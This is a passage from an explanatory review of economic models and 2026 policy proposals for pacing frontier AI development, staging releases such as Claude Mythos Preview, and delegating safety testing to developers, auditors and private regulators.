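Waiting can also allow time for a bad technology to turn good, for instance because researchers find a safeguard. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold in this case, provided that the change doesn't become easier at higher levels. A regulator with poor tests could then still have a reason to slow the firm down if someone else is making progress on reducing the danger.

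The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes a single firm with no foreign rival, a regulator that can see the technology's level and enforce the cap, and a firm that is never more cautious than society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They also do not say that governments should already have acted. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the proposed pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

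### Why a faster-growing technology may deserve slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that is more productive and improves faster but may be open to dangerous misuse. Society learns about the danger only by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the new technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

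A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the technology's productivity, *Q*, grow at rate *g*, and let *r* be the rate at which society discounts the future, with *r* greater than *g*. Adopting the technology brings a gain of *bQ* a year. If the technology is dangerous, the danger strikes with probability *λ* a year, whether or not this sector has adopted it. From then on, adopters lose *dQ* a year and cannot go back. Let *μ* be the probability that the technology is dangerous. It falls with every year that passes without a disaster. The present value of the damage is *dQ*/(*r* − *g*), so society should adopt once

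*μ* ≤ *b*(*r* − *g*) / (*λd*).

Faster growth makes the right-hand side smaller. If the technology grows by 1% a year, society should adopt it once *μ* falls to 40%. If it grows by 3% a year, society should wait until *μ* falls to 20%, which takes almost ten more years without a disaster. These figures are for a discount rate of 5%, a danger that strikes with probability 10% a year, and yearly losses as large as the yearly gains would have been.

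The result depends on the assumption that a disaster does more damage as the technology becomes more productive. If the damage is fixed instead, faster growth raises only the gains, and society should adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but it generally isn't enough to achieve the best path of adoption, because the danger differs between sectors.

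Fast adoption can overload other public services besides safety testing. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models workers who lose their jobs to AI and need retraining, for which places are limited. In the model, the number of displaced workers is the same at any speed, but when adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the queue for retraining grows and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% to 26%. AI must raise labour productivity by 7.2% to offset the harm from faster adoption.

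In this model, too, tighter retraining capacity doesn't always strengthen the case for slowing down. As capacity shrinks, the productivity gain needed to justify faster adoption first rises from 3.4% to 9.0%, then falls to 7.6%. When retraining places are scarce enough, many workers give up even under slow adoption, so speed makes less difference.

### What AI pacing might buy

Proposals to deliberately slow frontier AI are usually called pacing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two models of it in November 2026. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can make two promises at once. The first is to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The second is to limit how late any new capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake the leading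 country.

In the model, a company divides its compute, the chips and data centres that run AI, among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

[ *h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed ] × exp(−*S*),

where *F* is the capability of the best model and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of operating a model of that capability for a month. The second is the danger of building a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first kind of danger and leaves the total of the second unchanged, so it helps only if safety research raises *S* enough in the extra time.

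Most of the key inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work | 18 months at full speed | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe in that time | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Same, if government caps each company's risk as judged by outside assessors | 40% | AI Futures Project |
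| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan |
| Division of compute at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 0.0492 for three companies together | Gan |

Gan treats the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause. This implies that one month of safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The main results depend on that figure, which nobody has measured.

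Without safety research, the hazard of operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all the company's compute. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

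Gan also gives a policy that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year using all its compute for safety, then develops its models at the original pace. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest to build safety knowledge. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, a shorter version needs only 7.5 months of initial safety work, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan cannot say whether any policy works if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level.

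Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches development from 18 to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. Making the company do its research with models 21 months old raises the chance by 16.8 points. Even without safety progress, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more compute and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that rushing through those stages isn't itself riskier. With no safety progress, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

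These numbers are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, and a 75% chance of catastrophe is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. Lower estimates don't change the productivity thresholds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but they do mean that the same delay reduces risk by less. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed exactly at it for all 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe.

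A ceiling also needs evaluators who can measure the hazard. Gan assumes they can but concedes that this is an idealization. They would have to judge whether each company's monthly hazard is above or below about 1.6%, for an event that has never happened. If there are already too few evaluators to run ordinary tests, this form of pacing gives them a harder job. Limits on how companies divide their compute are easier to check, although inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

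The second paper suggests that companies could get much of the benefit without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses nearly the same inputs to compare taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received in the 18 months. Taking the extra compute from customers, most of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower estimate of the danger. Every capability still arrives on its original date. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested.

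This comparison depends on how companies use their compute. Capability research becomes the better source if it takes more than about 64% of compute at full speed. Gan reports that one frontier company, according to its 2026 accounts, devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. Research is also the better source if customers could not use the compute that research frees at the end, or if society will accept much larger losses of service. The case for slowing research is therefore weakest when a government wants to reduce risk modestly while giving up little, and stronger when it wants a large reduction.

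### When going faster is safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give the main economic treatment of Gan's distinction between the danger of having a technology and the danger of developing it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they call the first state risk and the second transition risk. They argue that faster technological progress often lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or does equally complete and permanent harm.

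With state risk, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Existing nuclear arsenals are an example. The cumulative risk is

∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed at *A*) d*A*,

where *δ*(*A*) is the yearly hazard at level *A*. A society that passes through a dangerous level in 10 years instead of 20 bears half as much risk there. If technology stops at any level with a positive hazard, catastrophe becomes certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its state in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

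Speed may have the opposite effect when the danger lies in developing something new. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^*ζ* but halves the time needed to make the same progress, so it multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(*ζ*−1). If *ζ* = 1, each experiment carries the same danger whenever it happens, and speed makes no difference. If *ζ* = 2, experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, and doubling the speed doubles the risk. Stopping development entirely would remove this danger, but slowing it might not reduce the danger at all.

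Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that progress has an indirect benefit. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a government that weighs the two will spend more on safety. The hazard may first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The effect is small in their illustration, where the world starts with a 65% chance of long-term survival and a sudden leap of ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

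Another of their examples is closer to the problem of limited evaluation capacity. Suppose the hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the danger that safeguards have not removed, which falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)² however fast technology moves. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, because the safeguards don't speed up with the technology. An agency that takes years to hire and train evaluators, whatever the industry does, resembles these safeguards.

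When Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine transition risk with good policy, they also assume that one safety effort reduces the danger of all the experiments under way at once, which favours speed. They think this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Most pre-deployment screening is like the laboratory equipment, since an hour an evaluator spends testing one product cannot be spent on another. Their result that good policy makes acceleration safer therefore gives less support to speeding up a technology whose main safeguard is case-by-case testing.

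In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) come closer to endorsing an intermediate speed than they did earlier. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. That rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

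The safest speed is easy to find in a simple case. Let *s* be the yearly hazard of existing technology and *c* the yearly hazard of new experiments at today's pace, and suppose that the latter grows with the square of the pace. At a pace *v*, with today's pace equal to 1, each unit of progress carries a risk of *s*/*v* + *cv*, which is smallest when

*v* = √(*s*/*c*).

The safest pace is half of today's if new experiments are four times as dangerous as existing technology, and twice today's if existing technology is four times as dangerous as new experiments. Trammell leaned towards the second ratio in 2020, in a discussion under leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared an early draft. Trammell guessed that most of the hazard then came from existing things like nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and used 80% as an illustrative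 share. The ratio may be very different for frontier AI, where much of the danger could come from systems not yet built.

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that the early draft treats safety policy as the choice of a single world government that weighs consumption against danger. He called this "assuming away approximately all of the problem" in a comment that another reader quoted. A world run this way would have no nuclear weapons and would have stopped COVID-19 at the start. Real countries bear only a small part of the damage they risk, politicians think about their own terms of office, and rivals fear falling behind. Growing richer doesn't remove these pressures, so it may not bring the promised spending on safety.

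Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept this as a limit on their argument. They write that bad policy could weaken or reverse the effect of acceleration, and that slowing down reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common. The basic point about state risk still holds, since it requires no assumption about policy. But without good policy, the model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe.

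The same objection weakens the case for speed limits. A country that fears a rival may refuse to set a cap or may drop it under pressure, and a cap in one country doesn't slow firms in another. Gan represents the rival as a fixed 12-month deadline, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't model a rival.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Governments would need this ability to slow development before they could enforce any of the rules in the models.

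In August, the AI Futures Project set out four more specific options for the leading American companies. As Gan summarizes them, the first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which all compute would serve customers. The second is to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. The third would require companies to do their AI research with older models, such as ones nine months behind the best. The fourth is a limit on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month, and outside assessors would judge whether the company stays within it.

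Only the last option adjusts to evidence about danger, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does. It also requires the most work from evaluators. A regulator could enforce the other three with fewer tests of the models, but those options would slow a safe technology as much as a dangerous one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September that slower gains in capability could give safety research and testing an extra year or two. He opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to the model's use in research, so evaluators would have time before the model speeds up the work they will have to assess next.

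Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one company's training run may therefore delay the technology as a whole by much less.

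Gan's assumption about safety research allows a rough estimate of how much such delays might reduce later hazard. If a month of research removes 8.3% of it, 60 to 90 days would remove about 16% to 23%, provided the rule postponed dangerous capabilities by that long. Two to three days would remove less than 1%. Anthropic's delay could achieve more if the company used the six weeks for safety work it would not otherwise have done, because the benefit would then come from the extra work rather than the later date.

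A fixed wait also has to match the time evaluators need. If they take four months to understand a much stronger model, a 90-day wait ends before they finish. If they need three weeks, the rest of the wait delays useful research without adding to what they know, unless someone uses the time to fix the problems they found.

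## The view that products should be released in stages and judged in use

A regulator that can't study every product thoroughly before release could let a small number of people use each one and watch what happens before deciding whether to release it to everyone else. Supporters of this approach argue that some harms appear only in use, so more testing beforehand wouldn't find them, and that every month of testing delays access to a useful product. Staged release also postpones part of the evaluators' work until there is evidence from actual use, though somebody still has to watch the first users and interpret the results.

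### Learning about harm from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people learn only by using the technology.

In the first of two periods, society chooses how widely to adopt a new technology. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If the technology is harmful, which has probability *μ*, full adoption also brings damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that society discovers the harm during the first period equals the share of possible uses it has adopted, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the truth.

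If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt fully at once whenever

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared, discounted by *δ*. Because of that last term, adopting a technology may be worthwhile even if society expects it to do more harm than good at first.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and *δ* is 0.9. The best level of adoption in the first period is then as follows.

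| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody learns anything | People learn from use and can reverse adoption | People learn from use but cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 45%, society expects to lose 0.35 in the first period and gain about 0.50 in the second, so adoption is worthwhile if it can back out. If it can't, it should not start. At 35%, it should adopt a little under half even without a way back, because the information is worth the risk. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft, since two of its printed solutions contain algebraic slips.)

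Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building safety, where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour only after wide adoption.

Monitoring is free in this model, and society grows more confident that a product is safe with every period in which no harm appears. But if an agency has too few staff to look for harm, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that the product is safe.

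### A test of a set size, followed by a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how many people should test a product before its full release. In their model, a developer has designed an AI product that may harm people who don't use it, for example by making fraud easier. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and developers tend to expect less of it than the rest of society does. A beta test, which releases the product to a limited number of users, reveals the harm with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of test users, *κ* is the number needed to be certain, and *α* lies between 0 and 1. If *α* is low, even a small test is informative.

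The best policy has two stages. If the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm, the regulator approves full release. Otherwise it allows only a test of a set size, and when the results arrive it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The best size is

*m* = *κ* × (*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Here *N* is the number of potential users. Λ is the gain per potential user that society expects from knowing the truth before full release, divided by the loss it expects from each test user.

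Suppose that a million people could use a product and each would gain $100. Society sees a 10% chance that every user causes $5,500 of harm to others, and otherwise expects no harm. The expected harm per user is $550, so society expects to lose $450 on each test user. If the test reveals the truth, the regulator can release the product in the 90% of cases in which it is harmless, an expected gain of $90 per potential user. Λ is therefore 90/450, or 0.2, if the test period and the later period count equally. With *κ* at 200,000 and *α* at one half, the best test has

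200,000 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 5)² = 50,000 users.

This test has an expected cost of $22.5 million and a 50% chance of revealing the truth, which makes it worth $45 million. Releasing the product to everybody at once would have an expected cost of $360 million, even after counting what society would learn. But under the two-stage policy, the regulator has to refuse release if the test reveals nothing, so even a harmless product has only a 50% chance of reaching the market.

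The government could instead make developers pay for all the harm their products turn out to cause. This would work if developers shared society's beliefs about that harm, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little.

| Developer's own estimate of the chance of harm | First users if the developer is fully liable | First users under the two-stage policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as society's | 50,000 | 50,000 |
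| 5% | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

Limited liability makes matters worse, because a developer ignores any damages beyond what it could pay. A regulator could in theory charge a tax in advance and raise it for optimistic developers, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic. A compulsory test is also not enough by itself, because a developer that bears almost none of the harm would still sell the product after a bad result.

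The two-stage policy avoids the problem because the regulator calculates the limit from society's beliefs alone. Every developer that is at least as optimistic as society wants at least 50,000 users, so they all reach the limit. The regulator needs to know how much people value the product and how informative the test is, but not what the developer thinks. However, if the regulator is too pessimistic, it will set the limit too low.

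Evaluation capacity affects the best size of the test. If weaker monitoring doubled *κ* to 400,000, the best test would shrink to 25,000 users and reveal the truth only a quarter of the time. The regulator would learn less from each test user, but each would expose other people to the same harm. The net value of testing would fall from $22.5 million to about $11 million.

The 2025 model begins with a finished product. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let developers choose how novel their products are. Approval at release is not enough in that version, because developers still design products that are too risky. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm.

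Judging products in use may also discourage firms from looking for harm before release. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can investigate a product only after it enters the market. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm early gains nothing and risks a fine. Giving the regulator power to ban products without proof of harm can restore the firm's incentive to investigate, but the regulator will then block some good products.

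### An entry fee and a hard quota

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo, who later proposed caps on scaling, studied a regulator that knows even less. The regulator again can't tell what the firm will learn as it develops or deploys a technology. The policy with the best worst-case result charges the firm a fixed fee to begin, charges nothing more up to a quota, and bans it from going beyond that quota.

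The regulator sets the quota at the level that maximizes the combined expected payoff of the firm and society, given what is known at the start. The fee equals the firm's expected gain from reaching that level without learning anything more. If the firm expects $30 million from a pilot of the permitted size, the fee is $30 million. The firm still takes part because new information can only improve its prospects.

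Once the firm has paid, the fee no longer affects its decisions, so it stops if it finds serious danger. A charge on each additional user could make it stop when society would want it to continue. The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where each month without a disaster may make a firm just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop on the same evidence. Without a hard quota, society's worst-case losses can be unlimited.

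Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on a limited scale under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set one up in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The EU's AI Act requires member states to establish sandboxes for AI. The comparison fits the quota better than the fee, because sandboxes usually relieve firms of rules, while the fee takes their whole expected gain.

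The quota, like the later speed limit, should change as the regulator learns. A firm's growing confidence is not a sufficient reason to raise it, so the regulator needs its own expertise. Without that expertise, the quota never changes, and even a safe technology stays confined to a pilot.

### How much testing should come first

Most supporters of staged release would still require some testing before people try a product. Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck (2024), in *Regulating New Product Testing*, estimate how much testing to require before sale. They use data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Europe required much less testing than the United States during that period.

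More testing gives doctors more information about a stent but deters some firms from entering the market. Losing the weakest products can help, because it leaves room for better ones and gives the makers of better ones more reason to test. Collard-Wexler and colleagues compare several rules with what an ideal planner could achieve by setting the tests for each product separately.

| Rule | Share of the ideal planner's welfare |
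|---|---|
| No required testing | 63% |
| At least 12 periods of testing for every product | 93% |
| At least 15 periods, set by a regulator that ignores how firms respond | 72% |
| A minimum level of quality, judged from the test results | 78% |

A quality threshold does worse than a minimum testing requirement because it demands the most testing from weak products. The best products pass quickly, even though more patients use them and would benefit from better information. A minimum is also easier for a short-staffed agency to apply, since the agency mainly has to check that firms ran the tests properly.

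The best minimum testing requirement is low for products of very uncertain quality, because few people would buy them and an expensive test would keep them off the market. This gives some support to a light first test for experimental products. But all testing in the model happens before sale, so the study can't show whether staged release would do better. The study also concerns a product's quality for patients whose doctors understand the product well, not harm to other people.

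### The cost of delay

Critics of an "FDA for AI" think that waiting for official approval would do far more harm than it prevented. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that the pursuit of perfect safety has led to many deaths.

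The main example for this view is beta-blockers. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Critics of the agency estimate that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. They argue that nobody blames officials for this "invisible graveyard", so the agency is too cautious.

The critics think delay would be even worse for AI. A drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A drug treats particular illnesses, but one model can help read scans, detect fraud and find security flaws, so holding it back slows all this work at once. Large companies can afford compliance teams and late launches, but start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. The critics also think that requiring approval for tools that generate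 speech might violate the First Amendment. They prefer voluntary testing, shared standards, rapid responses to specific threats and early access for people who defend computer systems.

The estimate of lives lost has the weaknesses that Carpenter and Ting identified. The 10 to 15 years also include discovery and clinical trials, so they are a poor guide to how long a review of an AI model would take. If a model that lasts a year is held for a three-month review, people can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose three months of the improvement. If every model arrives three months late, users are always three months behind. That is a real loss when models improve quickly, but a much smaller one than going without AI for a quarter of the time.

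Staged release reduces this drawback for the first users but not for everyone else. The critics' own proposal to give defenders early access is a form of staged release.

### Harms that a small release cannot reveal or undo

A limited release is a poor way to find rare harms. If none of 50,000 test users suffers a particular injury, the true rate could be as high as one in about 17,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean about 6,000 injuries. If the danger comes from one malicious person in a million, a random test group of 50,000 has only about a 5% chance of including such a person, and a group of carefully vetted users has a lower chance.

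Delayed harms are also a problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm seen during the test matches long-run harm on average. A disease that takes ten years to develop breaks this assumption, as does a weakness in an AI model that criminals take months to discover. A test that ended before such harm appeared would make the product look safer than it is.

In their model, the regulator can also withdraw a product completely, which is impossible once people have downloaded an AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Users can also remove the safeguards, so any staged release has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

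Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay*, analyses one way of doing this, in which selected defenders get a model first and the developer publishes the weights later. The head start works only if the defenders put protections in place before publication and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If defenders finish at rate *D* a year, attackers find a substitute at rate *A*, and the head start lasts *T* years, the chance of success is

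*D*/(*D* + *A*) × (1 − exp(−(*D* + *A*)*T*)).

With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a three-month head start succeeds about 42% of the time, and a longer one can raise that to at most 72%. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers are fast (4), a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success.

Withholding a model can hurt defenders more than attackers if attackers find substitutes sooner. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with a wider range and in 8% with a narrower one.

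### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies. Anthropic itself decided to limit the release, whereas the government requested the staggered release of GPT-5.6.

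Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, but first needed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try out the safeguards on a less risky model. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the announcement, found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

Others objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims. A sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, complained that it was unclear under what conditions the model had found flaws and what part humans had played. The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was more capable than its predecessors and significantly better at simulated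 multi-step attacks.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), published two months after the announcement by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is the most thorough outside review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. On these benchmarks combined, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because testers had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

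The evidence from actual use was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

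Two months of use by expert organizations thus left a basic question about the model unanswered. Answering it would have required some of them to search with an older model on the same budget. The organizations were also defenders, so their experience could show how useful the model was for protection but not how criminals would use it.

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). At Commey's illustrative rates, defenders would have had about a one-in-three chance of putting protections in place within nine weeks and before attackers found a substitute. Because Anthropic ran the model on its own systems rather than publishing the weights, it could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw access if it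 discovered misuse.

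## The view that developers, private auditors and machines should do the testing

Checking a test report usually takes much less work than running the test, as Xie's figures for drug companies suggest. Supporters of outside testing conclude that the state should focus on checking evidence about dangerous products and leave others to produce it. Developers could run the tests and pay the state to review them, private auditors could test under a government licence, or software could do part of the review.

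This would let evaluators cover many more products. An evaluator that can test 20 products a year, at ten weeks each, could check 200 if each check took one week. But if the number of products doubled every year while the staff grew by 20% a year, the evaluator would fall behind again after about four and a half years. A check is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, so the evaluator has to know whether the people who ran them were competent and honest.

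### Developers that test their own products

In the simplest arrangement, the developer does the testing and pays the regulator for the review, as drug makers do with the FDA. A regulator funded by fees may still struggle to hire staff. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from fees, at about $318 an hour. The agency still took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year.

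The European Union lets manufacturers of many products declare for themselves that the products meet safety rules. The manufacturers must test against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility if a product proves unsafe (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and run tests.

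A developer knows its product best but profits from its release. Callander and Li model how this conflict of interest affects the advice a regulator receives. One firm, the incumbent, sells the existing product, and the others sell nothing yet. If the regulator approves a new technology, every firm offers its own version and the best version takes the whole market. The firms know how good each version is, while the regulator receives only recommendations it can't check.

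A newcomer earns nothing without approval, so it recommends approval whenever its version would win, even if that version is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from this advice. The incumbent has profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win with something better than its existing product. The regulator can believe the incumbent's advice, but the incumbent does not recommend good innovations that a rival would sell.

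Suppose that the regulator is worried enough about harm to block the technology unless the incumbent recommends it, and that each firm's version has a 50% chance of beating the existing product. With *n* firms, the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5^*n*)/*n*.

| Firms | Chance that some version beats the existing product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 4 | 94% | 23% |
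| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition makes a good innovation more likely, but it also makes the regulator less likely to approve it. If the regulator instead approves by default, it makes the opposite error and lets harmful products through, because any newcomer that expects to win will argue for approval.

Callander and Li exclude cases in which firms can give the regulator hard evidence. Test results are hard evidence if the regulator can understand and repeat them, but an overloaded agency may lose that ability. A developer's test report then becomes much like the unverifiable advice in the model, so developer testing works only if the government keeps enough skilled people to check the results.

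### A market for regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a licensing scheme in which each company could choose among several private regulators and switch between them. The regulators could write rules, build testing tools and collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but each would have to show that it achieved the government's required outcomes or risk losing its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the profits would attract engineers and investors that a public agency could not.

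One worked example concerns AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces when it will license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and when developers must have hired one. A group of experts then judges applicants against the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that even the best known attacks can't make a model significantly more useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and revise the requirement as they learn, perhaps adding numerical measures later.

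This example is harder than the others Hadfield and Clark give. For self-driving cars, a government can count the accidents among each private regulator's clients. With biological weapons, years may pass without an attack even if a private regulator does poor work, so the experts would have to judge its methods instead of its results. That requires the same scarce skills as testing the models.

The proposal saves the most government work in an industry with many companies. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Supervising five private regulators to control five developers would save the government effort only if judging a regulator were much easier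 than testing a model.

### What a private audit can establish

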